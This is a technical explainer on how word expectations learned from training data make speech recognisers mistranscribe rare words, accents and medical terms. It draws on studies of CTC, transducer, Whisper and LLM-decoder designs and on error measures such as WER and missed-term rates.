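# How word expectations learned from training data distort speech recognition of children, accented speakers and specialists

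## How a speech recogniser combines sound with expected words

Automatic speech recognition uses a computer to convert recorded speech into written words. It produces captions, dictated letters and the text that voice assistants act on. A recogniser combines information about what vowels and consonants look like in a recording with information about which words exist and which tend to follow which. The information about words comes from training data, and it gives the recogniser expectations about what people will say before they speak.

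Those expectations resolve many ambiguities correctly, but they can also put a common word where the speaker used a rare one. Children, speakers with less well represented accents and dialects, and specialists using the terms of their field are most exposed to this because the training data contain few examples of their words or pronunciations. It is still an open question how many of the recognition errors for these speakers come from word expectations, but several studies find that unfamiliar sound matters more.

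### From audio to a transcript

The recogniser first cuts the recording into short overlapping slices called frames. *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each frame covers 25 milliseconds and a new one begins every 10 milliseconds, so a second of speech yields 100 frames. For each frame, the software computes the sound's energy in each of perhaps 80 or 128 frequency bands. An average word in English conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, or 25 frames, and speakers do not reliably pause between words.

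A neural network, the encoder, turns the frames into a shorter sequence of vectors, each of which also reflects the sound around it. The recogniser uses these vectors to build transcripts piece by piece. The pieces may be letters, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language), tokens (fragments of words) or whole words. There are too many possible continuations to follow them all, so the common search method, beam search, keeps only the partial transcripts with the best scores and extends each of them by one piece at a time. The best-scoring candidate at the end becomes the transcript. The search can drop a correct word that scores poorly early on, before later words could raise its score.

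### The decision rule

The score comes from Bayes' rule. Let X be the sequence of frames and W a candidate word sequence. The recogniser should choose the W that is most probable given the audio, P(W|X), which equals P(X|W) × P(W) / P(X). The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect the choice. What remains is the rule that Raissi, Rossenbach and Schlüter (2025), in *Analysis of Domain Shift across ASR Architectures*, give for classical recognisers:

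choose the W that maximises P(X|W) × P(W)

A speech recogniser can score each candidate transcript by multiplying two factors. The first is the acoustic evidence, which measures how well the audio fits the candidate, regardless of how likely its words are. The second is the word prior, the probability of the word sequence before the audio is considered. "They left their coats" and "they left there coats" sound alike, so the acoustic evidence cannot separate them, and the word prior favours the first. In practice, engineers add the logarithms of the two factors instead of multiplying, and they give the prior a weight tuned on a held-out set of recordings. The balance between sound and expectation therefore depends partly on this weight, and the best weight depends on whose recordings are in the set.

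A language model supplies the prior by multiplying together the probability of each word in a sentence given the words before it. The older kind, the n-gram model, uses only the previous two to four words and estimates each probability by counting. If "the patient has" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "asthma" follows it 20 times, the estimate is 0.02. A sequence that never occurs would get a probability of zero, so engineers "smooth" the counts by falling back on shorter sequences. Neural language models generalise better than counts do, as *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) explains, but they too can learn only from their training text.

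Two measures show how well a language model suits a given kind of speech. The out-of-vocabulary rate is the share of words in a text that are missing from the model's word list. A recogniser with a closed list can never output such a word, however clearly the speaker says it. A recogniser that works in tokens can spell the word out, though the prior may still make that spelling improbable. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N words to which the model gives probability P, it is P to the power −1/N. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among 100 equally likely words. Raissi and colleagues computed both measures for a language model built from audiobook text, and again for models built from text in each target field:

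| Text to predict | Audiobook model: out of vocabulary | Audiobook model: perplexity | Field's own model: out of vocabulary | Field's own model: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 0.4% | 146 | – | – |
| Biomedical text | 8.7% | 1,508 | 1.2% | 496 |
| Cards and rules of the game *Magic* | 2.7% | 1,048 | 0.8% | 34 |

The audiobook model's perplexity is about ten times as high on biomedical prose as on audiobook prose, and roughly one biomedical word in eleven is not on its word list. The card game is a milder case because most of its words are ordinary, though they appear in unfamiliar combinations. Its sentences are so formulaic that a model built from them predicts them very well. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that perplexity correlates well with a recogniser's error rate.

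### Where the word prior sits in four designs

For decades, recognisers used separate models to compute the two factors in the decision rule. An acoustic model supplied P(X|W), usually with the help of a pronunciation dictionary, and a language model supplied the word prior, P(W). Because the language model is separate, engineers can train it on text that has no accompanying audio and replace it without changing the acoustic model.

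Newer "end-to-end" recognisers directly estimate P(W|X), the probability of the words given the sound, using one network trained on recordings paired with transcripts. The network still learns a prior, called its internal language model, from the transcripts. Engineers often add an external language model, a separate model of text whose scores help determine which words the recogniser chooses.

The simplest end-to-end design is connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. For every frame, the network outputs a letter or a blank. A fixed procedure then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so "d i i n n _ n e r r" becomes "dinner", with the blank keeping the two n's separate. Given the audio, the choice at one frame does not depend on the letters chosen at the others. But in modern encoders every vector carries information from much of the recording, and according to *Mask The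 Bias* (2023), CTC models "still inadvertently learn an internal LM" this way. Jurafsky and Martin's conclusion that CTC does not implicitly learn a language model and needs an external one is therefore a little too simple. The transducer, a close relative of CTC, has a prior by design. A second network, the predictor, takes the text produced so far as input, and a third combines the predictor's output with the encoder's. Both designs can produce words while the speaker is still talking, which suits them to live captions and dictation.

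In an encoder-decoder model, a decoder network produces the transcript one token at a time, based on the encoded audio and all the previous tokens. The best-known example is OpenAI's Whisper. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) call its decoder an "audio-conditional language model" in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. The network combines acoustic evidence and the word prior in a single calculation, so no part of it can be separated out as P(W). Whisper's development shows how such a prior forms. Early versions tended to insert plausible but almost always incorrect names for the people speaking. Many of the training transcripts included the speaker's name, so the model learned to predict one, even though 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals it. The developers corrected this with a short round of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) on transcripts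 without speaker names.

The fourth design replaces the purpose-built decoder with a large language model (LLM) already trained on huge amounts of text. In Qwen3-ASR, from the Qwen team, an encoder reduces the audio to 12.5 vectors a second, a small "projector" converts them into a form that the language model accepts, and the language model produces the transcript. This kind of decoder gets its word prior from both its original training text and the transcripts used in its later speech training. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) presents this as a strength. It says the model transcribes from a high-level understanding of the audio "rather than relying solely on bottom-up acoustic pattern matching", and expects this to help with names, noise and dialects. For a speaker whose words are unusual, the same property could make recognition better or worse.

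Some systems combine more than one of the four designs. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which a CTC component drafts a transcript and an LLM decoder produces the final one from the audio and the draft. Its successor, described in the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), keeps the CTC component.

### What the training data contain

LibriSpeech, the standard research corpus for English, consists of about 1,000 hours of volunteers reading public-domain books aloud for the LibriVox project. *LibriTTS* (2019), which describes a corpus derived from it, reports that LibriSpeech has 2,484 speakers and is reasonably well balanced by gender and recording time, though this does not ensure a balance of ages or accents. The text for the accompanying language models comes from 14,500 public-domain books, with a vocabulary of 200,000 words, according to OpenSLR's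 *LibriSpeech language models, vocabulary and G2P models*. A prior built from these books reflects plenty of literary narration but very little of the language used in a cardiology ward or by a seven-year-old describing a playground quarrel. The corpus is also split into an easier "clean" half and a harder "other" half. Its makers ran an earlier recogniser over every speaker and put those with fewer errors into "clean", where, as Jurafsky and Martin observe, accents are closer to US English. The best scores in the field therefore come from speakers whose speech was already easier for a recogniser to transcribe.

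Whisper's training data are far broader. The original model learned from 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. About 438,000 of those hours were English transcription, and the rest covered 96 other languages and translation into English. Radford and colleagues filtered out transcripts that looked machine-made because they did not want the model to learn "transcript-ese". The later large-v3 version, however, learned mostly from machine transcripts. Its model card, OpenAI's *Whisper*, lists 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours transcribed by the previous Whisper, so four fifths of the transcripts carry whatever word expectations the older model had. Qwen3-ASR's encoder likewise learned from some 40 million hours of machine-labelled speech, most of it Chinese and English. Training on this much data has not made recognition equally accurate for all speakers.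 OpenAI acknowledges that Whisper's accuracy differs across accents and dialects, and that error rates may be higher for speakers of some races and ages.

An LLM decoder adds expectations learned from web text, where gaps are easier to count. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 open collections of training text for African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. An automatic classifier found it in between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents, depending on the collection. Even these figures seem too high, because native speakers who checked a sample of the flagged texts from one collection found no identifiable features of the variety in more than half of them. Many were lists of search terms or artists' names. The filters that developers use to select "high-quality" text widen the gap, since most of the 16 tested were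 more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans. The study does not list Qwen3 among the models trained on these collections, so its findings describe open web text in general rather than that decoder's training data.

### Counting errors

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). Software aligns the recogniser's output with a correct transcript, finds the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, and computes

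WER = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words in the correct transcript

If a child says "my ferret is asleep" and the recogniser outputs "my carrot is a sleep", "carrot" for "ferret" is one substitution, and "a sleep" for "asleep" counts as a substitution and an insertion. That makes three errors over four spoken words, a word error rate (WER) of 75%. Insertions can push WER past 100%. If someone says "yes please" and the recogniser outputs "yes please thank you for watching", the four extra words over two spoken words give a WER of 200%. Those extra words are a hallucination, which is text that corresponds to nothing in the audio.

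WER has two weaknesses as a way to compare groups. It gives every word the same weight, so missing the name of a drug counts no more than missing "the". It also counts differences in spelling and format as errors. Radford and colleagues standardised the reference transcript and the recogniser's output before scoring, which cut the measured WER by up to half on several test sets, usually because of a quirk in how the reference transcripts were written.

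### Unfamiliar sound and unfamiliar words

The cause of a high WER cannot be identified from the score alone. Jurafsky and Martin list typical error rates from around 2023–24 of 1.4% for clean audiobooks and 16.2% for interviews with African American speakers. The two sets differ in accent, grammar and vocabulary, and the audiobooks are read aloud while the interviews are conversation. Engineers call a difference between training data and actual use a domain shift. It can be in the sound, the words or both, and separating the two requires an experiment.

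Raissi and colleagues changed the words while keeping the sound nearly constant. They built a speech synthesiser from LibriSpeech voices and adjusted it until recognisers made about as many errors on its audiobook sentences as on real recordings. They then used it to read biomedical text with the same voices and recording conditions. A CTC recogniser's word error rate rose from 5.9% on the synthetic audiobook speech to 10.8% on one of the biomedical sets, even with a language model built from medical text. Medical terms also contain runs of phonemes that are rare in novels, so the sound differed somewhat, but most of the difference was in the words.

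The reverse case is Fair-Speech, a collection of about 26,000 recordings from US speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) reports that everyone in it reads the same prompted sentences, so vocabulary cannot explain a difference between groups. The larger Qwen3-ASR model had a word error rate (WER) of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. The error gap (one group's WER minus the other's) was 5.7 percentage points, and the error ratio (one group's WER divided by the other's) was about 3.

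When speakers say identical sentences, the word prior P(W) is the same for all of them, so any difference in recognition accuracy must start with the sound. But when the audio fits every candidate about equally badly, the choice between them depends more on the prior. A mismatch purely in sound can therefore still cause the recogniser to replace the right words with common ones.

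## How a word prior can outweigh what was said

### The decision rule as odds

When two candidate transcripts compete, only their relative scores matter. Dividing the score of candidate A by the score of candidate B and taking natural logarithms gives

log [P(A|X) / P(B|X)] = log [P(X|A) / P(X|B)] + log [P(A) / P(B)]

The left side is the log-odds of A over B given the audio. The right side adds the acoustic evidence to the word prior. The recognizer outputs A if the total is positive and B if it is negative. Because the terms add, a strong enough prior can outweigh any acoustic evidence short of certainty.

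In an invented example, a clinician dictates "ileus", a condition in which the bowel stops moving its contents along. The recording fits "ileus" 20 times as well as "alias", but the recogniser's prior comes from general text, where "alias" is 100 times as common.

| | Odds | Log-odds for "ileus" |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic evidence | 20 to 1 for "ileus" | +3.0 |
| Word prior | 100 to 1 for "alias" | −4.6 |
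| Total | 5 to 1 for "alias" | −1.6 |

The recogniser outputs "alias", although the sound clearly favoured the right word.

Noise makes this worse because it hides the differences between the two words. If it cuts the acoustic odds from 20 to 1 down to 2 to 1, the total falls to −3.9 and "alias" becomes 50 times as likely as the other word. An unfamiliar accent or a child's voice can do the same even in a quiet room. With no speech, only the prior is left, and Whisper then "writes a sentence anyway", according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026).

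The result also depends on how much weight engineers give the prior. At half weight, the prior contributes −2.3 instead of −4.6, and "ileus" wins by 2 to 1. "Ileus" wins at any weight below about 0.65. A weight that works best for everyday speech may therefore be too high for this clinician.

The rule is sound. If the people using the recogniser say "alias" 100 times as often as "ileus", then five out of six recordings with this pattern of sound contain "alias", and the recogniser is right to choose it. The mistake comes from applying one population's word frequencies to another. If "ileus" is ten times as common as "alias" on a surgical ward, the correct total there is +5.3, or 200 to 1 for "ileus".

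The same prior helps with ordinary sentences. Suppose someone says "she wrote under an alias" as a lorry passes, and the damaged audio favours "ileus" by 5 to 1. The prior outweighs the audio, and "alias" wins by 20 to 1. Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, measured how much a language model can help when sound is missing. They restricted a CTC recogniser to a window of 0.3 seconds of sound, about the length of one word, and its WER on audiobooks rose from 5.00% to 40.83%. Adding an external language model reduced that to 18.05%. With the full recording available, the same language model only cut WER from 5.00% to 3.88%. The language model was trained on book text, so it suited these speakers unusually well. The short window may also have weakened the recogniser's own knowledge of word order, as the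 researchers point out, in which case the external model was partly replacing that knowledge as well as making up for missing sound.

### What happens to rare words

Recognisers do worse on rare words, as we would expect if priors matter. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) reports that one recogniser missed 1.5% of common words in LibriSpeech, 8.9% of rare words and 32.9% of very rare ones, which occur less than about once in three million words. Poor audio cannot explain all of this, because for 54% of the words the recogniser missed, common and rare together, at least one of two other recognisers got the word right from the same recording. But 21.6% of the very rare words were missed by all three.

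A high error rate on rare words does not prove that common words replaced them. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) found that a recogniser got 58.8% of rare words wrong, with "rare" covering the least frequent 1% of running text. That analysis grouped errors by the word in the correct transcript and ignored the word the recogniser produced. Rare words can also fail because they contain unusual sound sequences or have spellings that can't be guessed from their sound.

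Huber and Waibel (2025), in *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition*, collected names that a Whisper-based recogniser repeatedly got wrong. It transcribed "PIPOW", the name of a framework, as "PayPal", which is what a strong word prior would produce. But it transcribed "Lottia", a genus of sea snails, as "Lodea" in one recording and "Latia" in another, which look more like phonetic spellings of an unfamiliar word.

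*BlasBench* (2026), a test of Irish speech recognition, compares how two recognisers transcribed a recording of someone saying in Irish that a person was moved to Addenbrooke hospital in Cambridge. A version of Whisper produced "in the next day ill be back to edinburghs hospital in cambridge". A recogniser built on another model, XLS-R, turned "addenbrooke" into "adan bhrog", which is not a name but is close to the sound. Whisper's version is fluent, so someone who had not heard the recording would have little reason to doubt it. Whisper's training data contained very little Irish, so it had few examples of either the sounds or the words.

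### How a recogniser learns a prior from transcripts

In the "ileus" example, the prior was a separate number that an engineer could look up and change. An end-to-end recogniser has no such number, and it may have been trained without any text-only data. It still acquires an internal language model because of what its training rewards.

At each training step, an encoder-decoder network receives a recording and the correct transcript up to some point, and it estimates the probability of the next token. Huber and Waibel write this as

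P(Y_t | Y_0, …, Y_{t−1}; X)

where Y_t is the next token, Y_0 to Y_{t−1} are the tokens before it, and X is the audio. Training then adjusts the network to make the correct token more probable. When a word is clear, the audio is enough. When a speaker mumbles the word after "thank", the network does better if it has also learned that "you" usually comes next. Over thousands of hours of recordings, it picks up many such regularities.

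Even a perfect network would have a prior, because its training target, P(W|X), combines the acoustic evidence with how often each word sequence occurs in the training data. A network that estimated P(W|X) perfectly for audiobooks would be biased toward word sequences common in audiobooks.

Yang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Context-Dependent Internal Language Model Estimation for CTC*, define the internal language model as

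P_ILM(W) = Σ_X Pr(X) P(W|X)

The recogniser's prior for a word sequence W is the average probability it gives W across all possible recordings, with each recording weighted by how often it occurs. Nobody can calculate this average, so researchers approximate it, often so they can subtract it from the recogniser's scores.

Zeineldeen and colleagues estimated the internal language model of an encoder-decoder recogniser trained on LibriSpeech. Its perplexity on audiobook speech was 110 per token, which can't be compared with per-word perplexities. They then added external language models of varying quality. Improving the external model reduced WER as long as its perplexity was below about 100. Above that, its quality made almost no difference. The researchers think this is likely because the internal model dominates whenever it predicts better than the external one.

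### Why some designs learn stronger priors

The more of its earlier output a recogniser uses as context, the more it can learn about word order. If it outputs phonemes and uses only the previous one, it can learn that "t" often follows "s", which is as true of medical notes as of novels. A recogniser that uses everything it has produced so far can learn whole phrases.

The size of the output units also matters. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word may need several, and at each one the network can favour a more common continuation. Raissi and colleagues found that one of their recognisers needed 1.1 tokens per word for audiobook text and 1.6 for biomedical text.

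Their experiment with synthetic speech kept the voices the same while changing the subject, and its results can be used to compare recogniser designs. Each recogniser in the table had an external neural language model trained on text from the relevant field. The figures are word error rates.

| Recogniser | Output units | Earlier output considered | Audiobooks | Biomedical text | Card game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
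| CTC | Phonemes | None | 4.8% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Transducer | Phonemes | One phoneme | 4.9% | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| Transducer | Tokens | Everything so far | 5.0% | 15.6% | 6.4% |
| Encoder-decoder | Tokens | Everything so far | 4.3% | 12.1% | 5.0% |

The two transducers perform almost equally well on audiobooks, but on biomedical text the one that uses tokens and its full history makes over 60% more errors, even after the researchers subtracted an estimate of its internal language model. They attribute the difference mainly to the kind of internal model each recogniser learns, but they did not measure those models directly. They also changed the units and the length of history together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The encoder-decoder model has the same kind of units and an equally long history, yet it handled the biomedical text better than the token-based transducer, so other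 parts of the design must matter too.

### Whether CTC learns a prior

CTC is the hardest case to settle because it predicts the output for each frame independently. *Mask The Bias* argued that a CTC model's encoder still learns word patterns. *Regarding the Existence of the Internal Language Model in CTC-Based E2E ASR* (Zhao and Bell, 2025) tested this by silencing randomly chosen words in LibriSpeech recordings and counting errors only on the words still audible. A recogniser that relies on word patterns should make more errors on those words when their neighbours are silenced.

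To check the method, they first applied it to a recogniser with a separate language model. They summarised each result as a slope, where a slope of 10 means that silencing a tenth of the words adds one percentage point to the WER of the rest. The slope was 18.9 with a large model of four-word sequences built from books, and 7.1 with a small model of two-word sequences built from transcripts. They could therefore use the method to distinguish a strong prior from a weak one.

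They then fine-tuned or trained several CTC recognisers on 960 hours of speech. The slopes were all between 6.8 and 7.2, whether the recogniser produced letters or tokens and whatever pre-training it had received. An encoder-decoder model had a slope of 13.0. A CTC recogniser fine-tuned on 10 hours had a slope of 28.6, against 6.9 for one fine-tuned on 960 hours, whereas more training data should strengthen an internal language model and so make the slope steeper. Zhao and Bell found no strong evidence of an internal language model in CTC, but left open whether one might appear with more than 960 hours of data.

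The 10-hour result also shows a limit of the test, because silencing words makes recognition harder for a recogniser with poor acoustic knowledge even if it has no word prior. The two-word language model gave a slope of about 7, so the same slope in a CTC recogniser could mean either a weak internal model or none.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that a CTC recogniser learns a weak prior about which tokens follow which. They used a recogniser trained on audiobooks to transcribe TED talks with an external language model, and corrected its scores for what it had learned from its training transcripts. Correcting only for how common each token was gave a word error rate of 14.9%. Their best correction that also used the preceding tokens gave 13.8%. The preceding tokens should not have helped if the recogniser had learned nothing about token order. On audiobooks, the choice of correction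 made little difference, which fits a prior that causes most of its errors when the subject changes.

Zhao and Bell also found that how a recogniser is trained can matter more than which design it uses to produce text. They trained an encoder jointly with a CTC output and a decoder, as is common, then used only the CTC output to produce text. The slope was 10.9, well above that of a model trained with CTC alone. Some of the word patterns had ended up in the encoder, so discarding the decoder did not remove them.

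### How one wrong word leads to another

An encoder-decoder model uses earlier tokens to predict the next one. During training, those tokens usually come from the correct transcript, but in use they come from the model's own output, including its mistakes.

To continue the invented example, suppose the clinician says "ileus and distension", where distension is swelling of the abdomen. The sound favours "distension" over "distinction" by 20 to 1. After "ileus and", the prior also favours "distension", by 10 to 1, so the combined odds are 200 to 1 for the correct word. But if the recogniser has misheard "ileus" as "alias", the prior favours "distinction" by 50 to 1. "Distinction" is then 2.5 times as likely as "distension", even though the clinician said "distension" just as clearly.

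Beam search can sometimes repair this. Suppose "distension" is as likely after "ileus and" as "distinction" is after "alias and". Across both words, the sound then favours the correct pair by 400 to 1 and the prior favours the wrong pair by 100 to 1, so the correct pair wins by 4 to 1. Beam search recovers both words if it has kept "ileus" among its candidates. A greedy search, which keeps only the best candidate at each step, has already discarded "ileus".

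A wide search does not remove the problem altogether. When Zeineldeen and colleagues kept 64 candidates, search mistakes accounted for only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points of WER, so in most of the remaining errors the wrong transcript must have scored higher than the correct one.

Zhao and Bell's experiment suggests how much a recogniser can depend on neighbouring words. With all words audible, the WER was 10.1% with the large language model and 14.9% with the two-word model. When the researchers silenced 40% of the words, the WER on the rest was 17.7% with either model, so the large model no longer had any advantage. A missing word differs from a wrong one, but both deprive the language model of context it needs. A good language model may therefore help less with speakers whose words the recogniser often misses, and mistakes may also be more likely to spread to neighbouring words.

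Whisper processes long recordings in 30-second windows and can use the text from one window as a prompt for the next, which can also carry errors forward. According to *Source code for expert.data.annotation.transcribe*, the documentation of a Whisper-based tool, switching this setting off may make the text less consistent but makes the model less likely to get stuck repeating itself. Such repetition can begin within a single clip. In one BlasBench example, Whisper transcribed a four-word Irish sentence meaning "give help to the team" as "to a coward", repeated for 333 tokens.

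### A test with sound-alike phrases

A mondegreen is a misheard phrase that still makes some sense, such as "José, can you see" for "O say can you see". Speech recognisers produce them too. *OWLS* (2025) gave models speech in other languages and told them to transcribe it as English. Given an Afrikaans sentence saying that all citizens of Vatican City are Roman Catholic, one model wrote "Alabama cares for the development of the reservation".

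*MondegreensEval* (Kang, 2026) used mondegreens to test whether a word prior can override sound. Each of its 190 pairs of phrases contains a familiar original and a mondegreen, such as "kiss the sky" and "kiss this guy". Song lyrics supply 114 of the pairs, everyday phrases 41 and prayers 35. The two phrases in a pair are never pronounced identically, so the sound always contains a difference that could distinguish them. A speech synthesiser read every phrase in one American English voice, and Kang added increasing amounts of noise. At the noisiest setting, −5 decibels, the noise was about three times as powerful as the speech.

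Kang tested five sizes of Whisper and wav2vec2, a CTC recogniser with no external language model, using two measures:

- The confusion rate is the share of mondegreen recordings for which the output is closer in spelling to the original phrase than to the mondegreen. Badly garbled outputs do not count.
- The bias score is the log-probability that Whisper gives the original minus the log-probability it gives the mondegreen, when the audio contains the mondegreen. A positive score means that the phrase nobody said is the more probable of the two.

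| Recogniser | Confusion, clean | Confusion, 5 dB | Confusion, −5 dB | Pairs with positive bias, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 | 4.7% | 9.5% | 0.5% | – |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.4% | 8.9% | 17.9% | 76% |
| Whisper medium | 8.4% | 12.1% | 20.5% | 80% |
| Whisper small | 8.4% | 11.6% | 18.4% | 76% |
| Whisper base | 8.4% | 14.2% | 13.2% | – |
| Whisper tiny | 8.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 72% |

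The confusion rates broadly follow the log-odds calculation. Every Whisper model confused phrases more often in heavy noise than in clean audio, and the medium model had the highest rate, at 20.5%. Confusion was also concentrated among phrases that sound alike, where the acoustic evidence is weakest. For the 74 least similar pairs, the rate stayed below 5% even in the worst noise. Model size had no consistent effect on the rates.

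Not every confusion comes from a language model, though. On clean audio, wav2vec2 confused 9 pairs and most Whisper models confused 16. At 5 decibels, wav2vec2 had a slightly higher confusion rate than Whisper large-v3. Its rate fell to near zero at −5 decibels only because its output was too garbled to count. Wav2vec2 is an imperfect control, since it was trained on far less transcribed speech than Whisper and its acoustic knowledge differs. Still, its results suggest that much of Whisper's confusion on clean audio could come from errors in recognizing sounds.

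The bias scores are harder to interpret. Kang takes them as evidence of a widespread bias towards familiar phrases that often does not yet cause errors. But the score is the left side of the log-odds equation, so it already includes the acoustic evidence. A positive score means that the model gave the wrong phrase a higher probability than the right one, which should normally show up in the transcript. Whisper medium's average score was +20.3, or odds of several hundred million to one for the wrong phrase, yet on clean audio its output was closer to that phrase in only 8.4% of cases.

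This may be partly because longer or oddly written phrases get lower total probabilities whatever the audio contains, and Kang describes no correction for length. The scores were also positive for many pairs that hardly sound alike. Of the 190 pairs, 72% had positive scores, but only 116 were more similar, so at least 21 of the least similar pairs must have had positive scores. Scoring the same phrases without audio would help to separate the prior from other influences on the score. Until someone does that, the confusion rate is the better guide to how often the model picks the wrong phrase.

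Kang also tried to locate the prior within Whisper by switching off the "condition_on_prev_tokens" setting. This did not change the confusion rates of the medium and large-v3 models. Kang infers that the prior is in the network's attention weights and does not depend on the tokens the network has already produced.

The experiment does not support that inference. Despite its name, the setting controls only whether Whisper carries over text from an earlier segment of audio. According to the Transformers software library's documentation for OpenAI's Whisper, a recording of up to 30 seconds is processed in a single call when timestamps are off, as they were here. The benchmark's short phrases had no earlier segment, so switching the setting off should have given identical results. Within each phrase, Whisper still predicted every token from the ones before it. The attention weights are part of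 how it uses those tokens, so the two explanations are not real alternatives.

Kang acknowledges that the setting removes only context from other utterances, and says that a proper control would need a matching version of Whisper with CTC in place of the decoder, which does not exist. Zhao and Bell had built something close to it, a CTC recogniser made by fine-tuning the encoder of Whisper medium on LibriSpeech. Its slope in the silenced-word test was 6.8, about the same as for the other pure CTC models. Running the 190 pairs through that recogniser would better show how many confusions depend on the decoder.

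## Specialist vocabulary: familiar voices, unfamiliar words

A specialist may have the same kind of voice as the speakers in a recogniser's training data but use words that are rare or absent there. Specialist speech is therefore best for studying the effect of words alone. Raissi and colleagues come closest to isolating this effect with an experiment in which LibriSpeech-like voices read biomedical text and *Magic* cards.

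### What happens when mainly the words change

An audiobook language model's perplexity is about ten times as high on the biomedical text as on audiobooks, so the researchers gave each recogniser a neural language model trained on text from the field. The word error rates below therefore show the errors that remain after the most obvious fix. The three biomedical columns are test sets from different years, and the 2022 set was used during development.

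| Recogniser | Output units | Audiobooks | Biomedical 2022 | Biomedical 2021 | Biomedical 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triphone hybrid | Phonemes | 4.6% | 8.5% | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| Diphone hybrid | Phonemes | 4.8% | 9.3% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| CTC | Phonemes | 4.8% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 10.1% |
| Transducer | Phonemes | 4.9% | 9.6% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Encoder-decoder | Tokens | 4.3% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 12.1% |
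| Transducer | Tokens | 5.0% | 15.6% | 14.7% | 13.8% |

The hybrids are modern versions of the classical design, with a neural network for the sounds and a separate language model for the words. On the 2022 set, the error rate nearly doubled for the triphone hybrid and tripled for the token-based transducer. The token-based transducer also did worst on that set, making over 60% more errors than the phoneme-based transducer, compared with 43% more on the 2021 set and 34% more on the 2023 set.

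A phoneme recogniser avoids the problem of specialist words breaking into many tokens. It represents a word like "pneumothorax" as a string of sounds that were in its training data, and the external language model does most of the work of choosing the word. The researchers suggest that smaller tokens might also work better on a new subject, even if they are not the best choice for audiobooks.

A model can use more context and still do well on specialist vocabulary. The triphone hybrid takes account of the phonemes on both sides of each sound, and it did best of all on biomedical text. This kind of context applies to any subject, since the "t" in "tree" differs from the "t" in "team" because of the sound that follows it.

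Raissi and colleagues also tested whether a token-based transducer handles specialist terms better when it can write any word than when it is restricted to a fixed vocabulary. The unrestricted version had a lower error rate on the 2022 set (14.3% against 15.6%), the same rate on the 2021 set and a higher one on the 2023 set (14.5% against 13.8%). The researchers suspect that the freedom did not help consistently because the transducer's internal language model was too strong and there was too little biomedical text to train the external one.

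Mismatched expectations explain only part of the rise in errors. Biomedical prose is harder to predict than audiobooks, even for a model trained on it. The word-level neural model trained on biomedical text had a perplexity of 165 on that text, while its audiobook counterpart had 78 on audiobooks. The card game is easier to predict. Its own model had a perplexity of only 21, so one would expect fewer errors than on audiobooks, yet the triphone hybrid had a 4.6% error rate on both and the token-based transducer did worse on the card game. The unfamiliar subject therefore probably added some errors, even where the two error rates were equal.

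Changing the language model while keeping the recordings and the acoustic model the same shows the word prior's effect more clearly. On the 2022 set, the triphone hybrid had a WER of 10.7% with a model of four-word sequences from biomedical text and 8.5% with the neural language model.

The use of synthetic speech limits how far these results generalise. The researchers had no real recordings of the same people reading biomedical text, so they could only use audiobook sentences to check that the synthetic voices were realistically difficult. If the synthesiser garbled a drug name, the resulting error counted against the recogniser. The synthesiser also built its speech from phonemes, which may have helped the phoneme recognisers, although all the designs did about equally well on synthetic audiobooks. The biomedical material was written prose, without the hesitations, abbreviations and competing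 pronunciations heard on a ward round.

### Measuring errors on the words that matter

Real specialist speech needs a different measure, because an ordinary WER can look good while the important words are wrong. Piskala (2025), in *PROFASR-BENCH*, gives the example of a recogniser that wrote "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine, for "hydralazine", a drug that lowers blood pressure. Suppose a doctor dictates this invented instruction:

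"The patient's blood pressure remained high overnight so please start hydralazine ten milligrams by mouth four times a day and check it again before breakfast."

If the recogniser gets only the drug's name wrong, it makes one error in 25 words, a word error rate (WER) of 4%. A second recogniser gets the name right but drops "the", "so" and "a", for a WER of 12%. The first has a third of the second's WER, but only its transcript could lead a nurse to give the wrong medicine.

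Important words are even rarer in conversation. Behling (2026) found in *MedWER* that medical terms make up 2.7% of the words in PriMock57, a set of mock consultations with a family doctor. A recogniser could replace each of them with one wrong word, get everything else right, and still have a WER below 3%.

The simplest remedy is to count only the terms:

missed-term rate = terms in the correct transcript that the recogniser missed / all terms in the correct transcript

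*Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026) uses a measure of this kind for medical speech in Hausa, a West African language, with 790 term occurrences in 250 recordings. The measure does not penalise terms that the recogniser adds. A recogniser could therefore get an excellent score even if its medical prior were so strong that it turned ordinary words into drug names. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) is stricter about names of several words, counting them as correct only if every word is right.

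Behling's measure also counts added terms. It keeps only the terms in both transcripts that appear on a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury, then calculates WER on what remains. Each term counts as one unit, so transcribing "insulin glargine" as "insulin lispro" gets no credit for "insulin".

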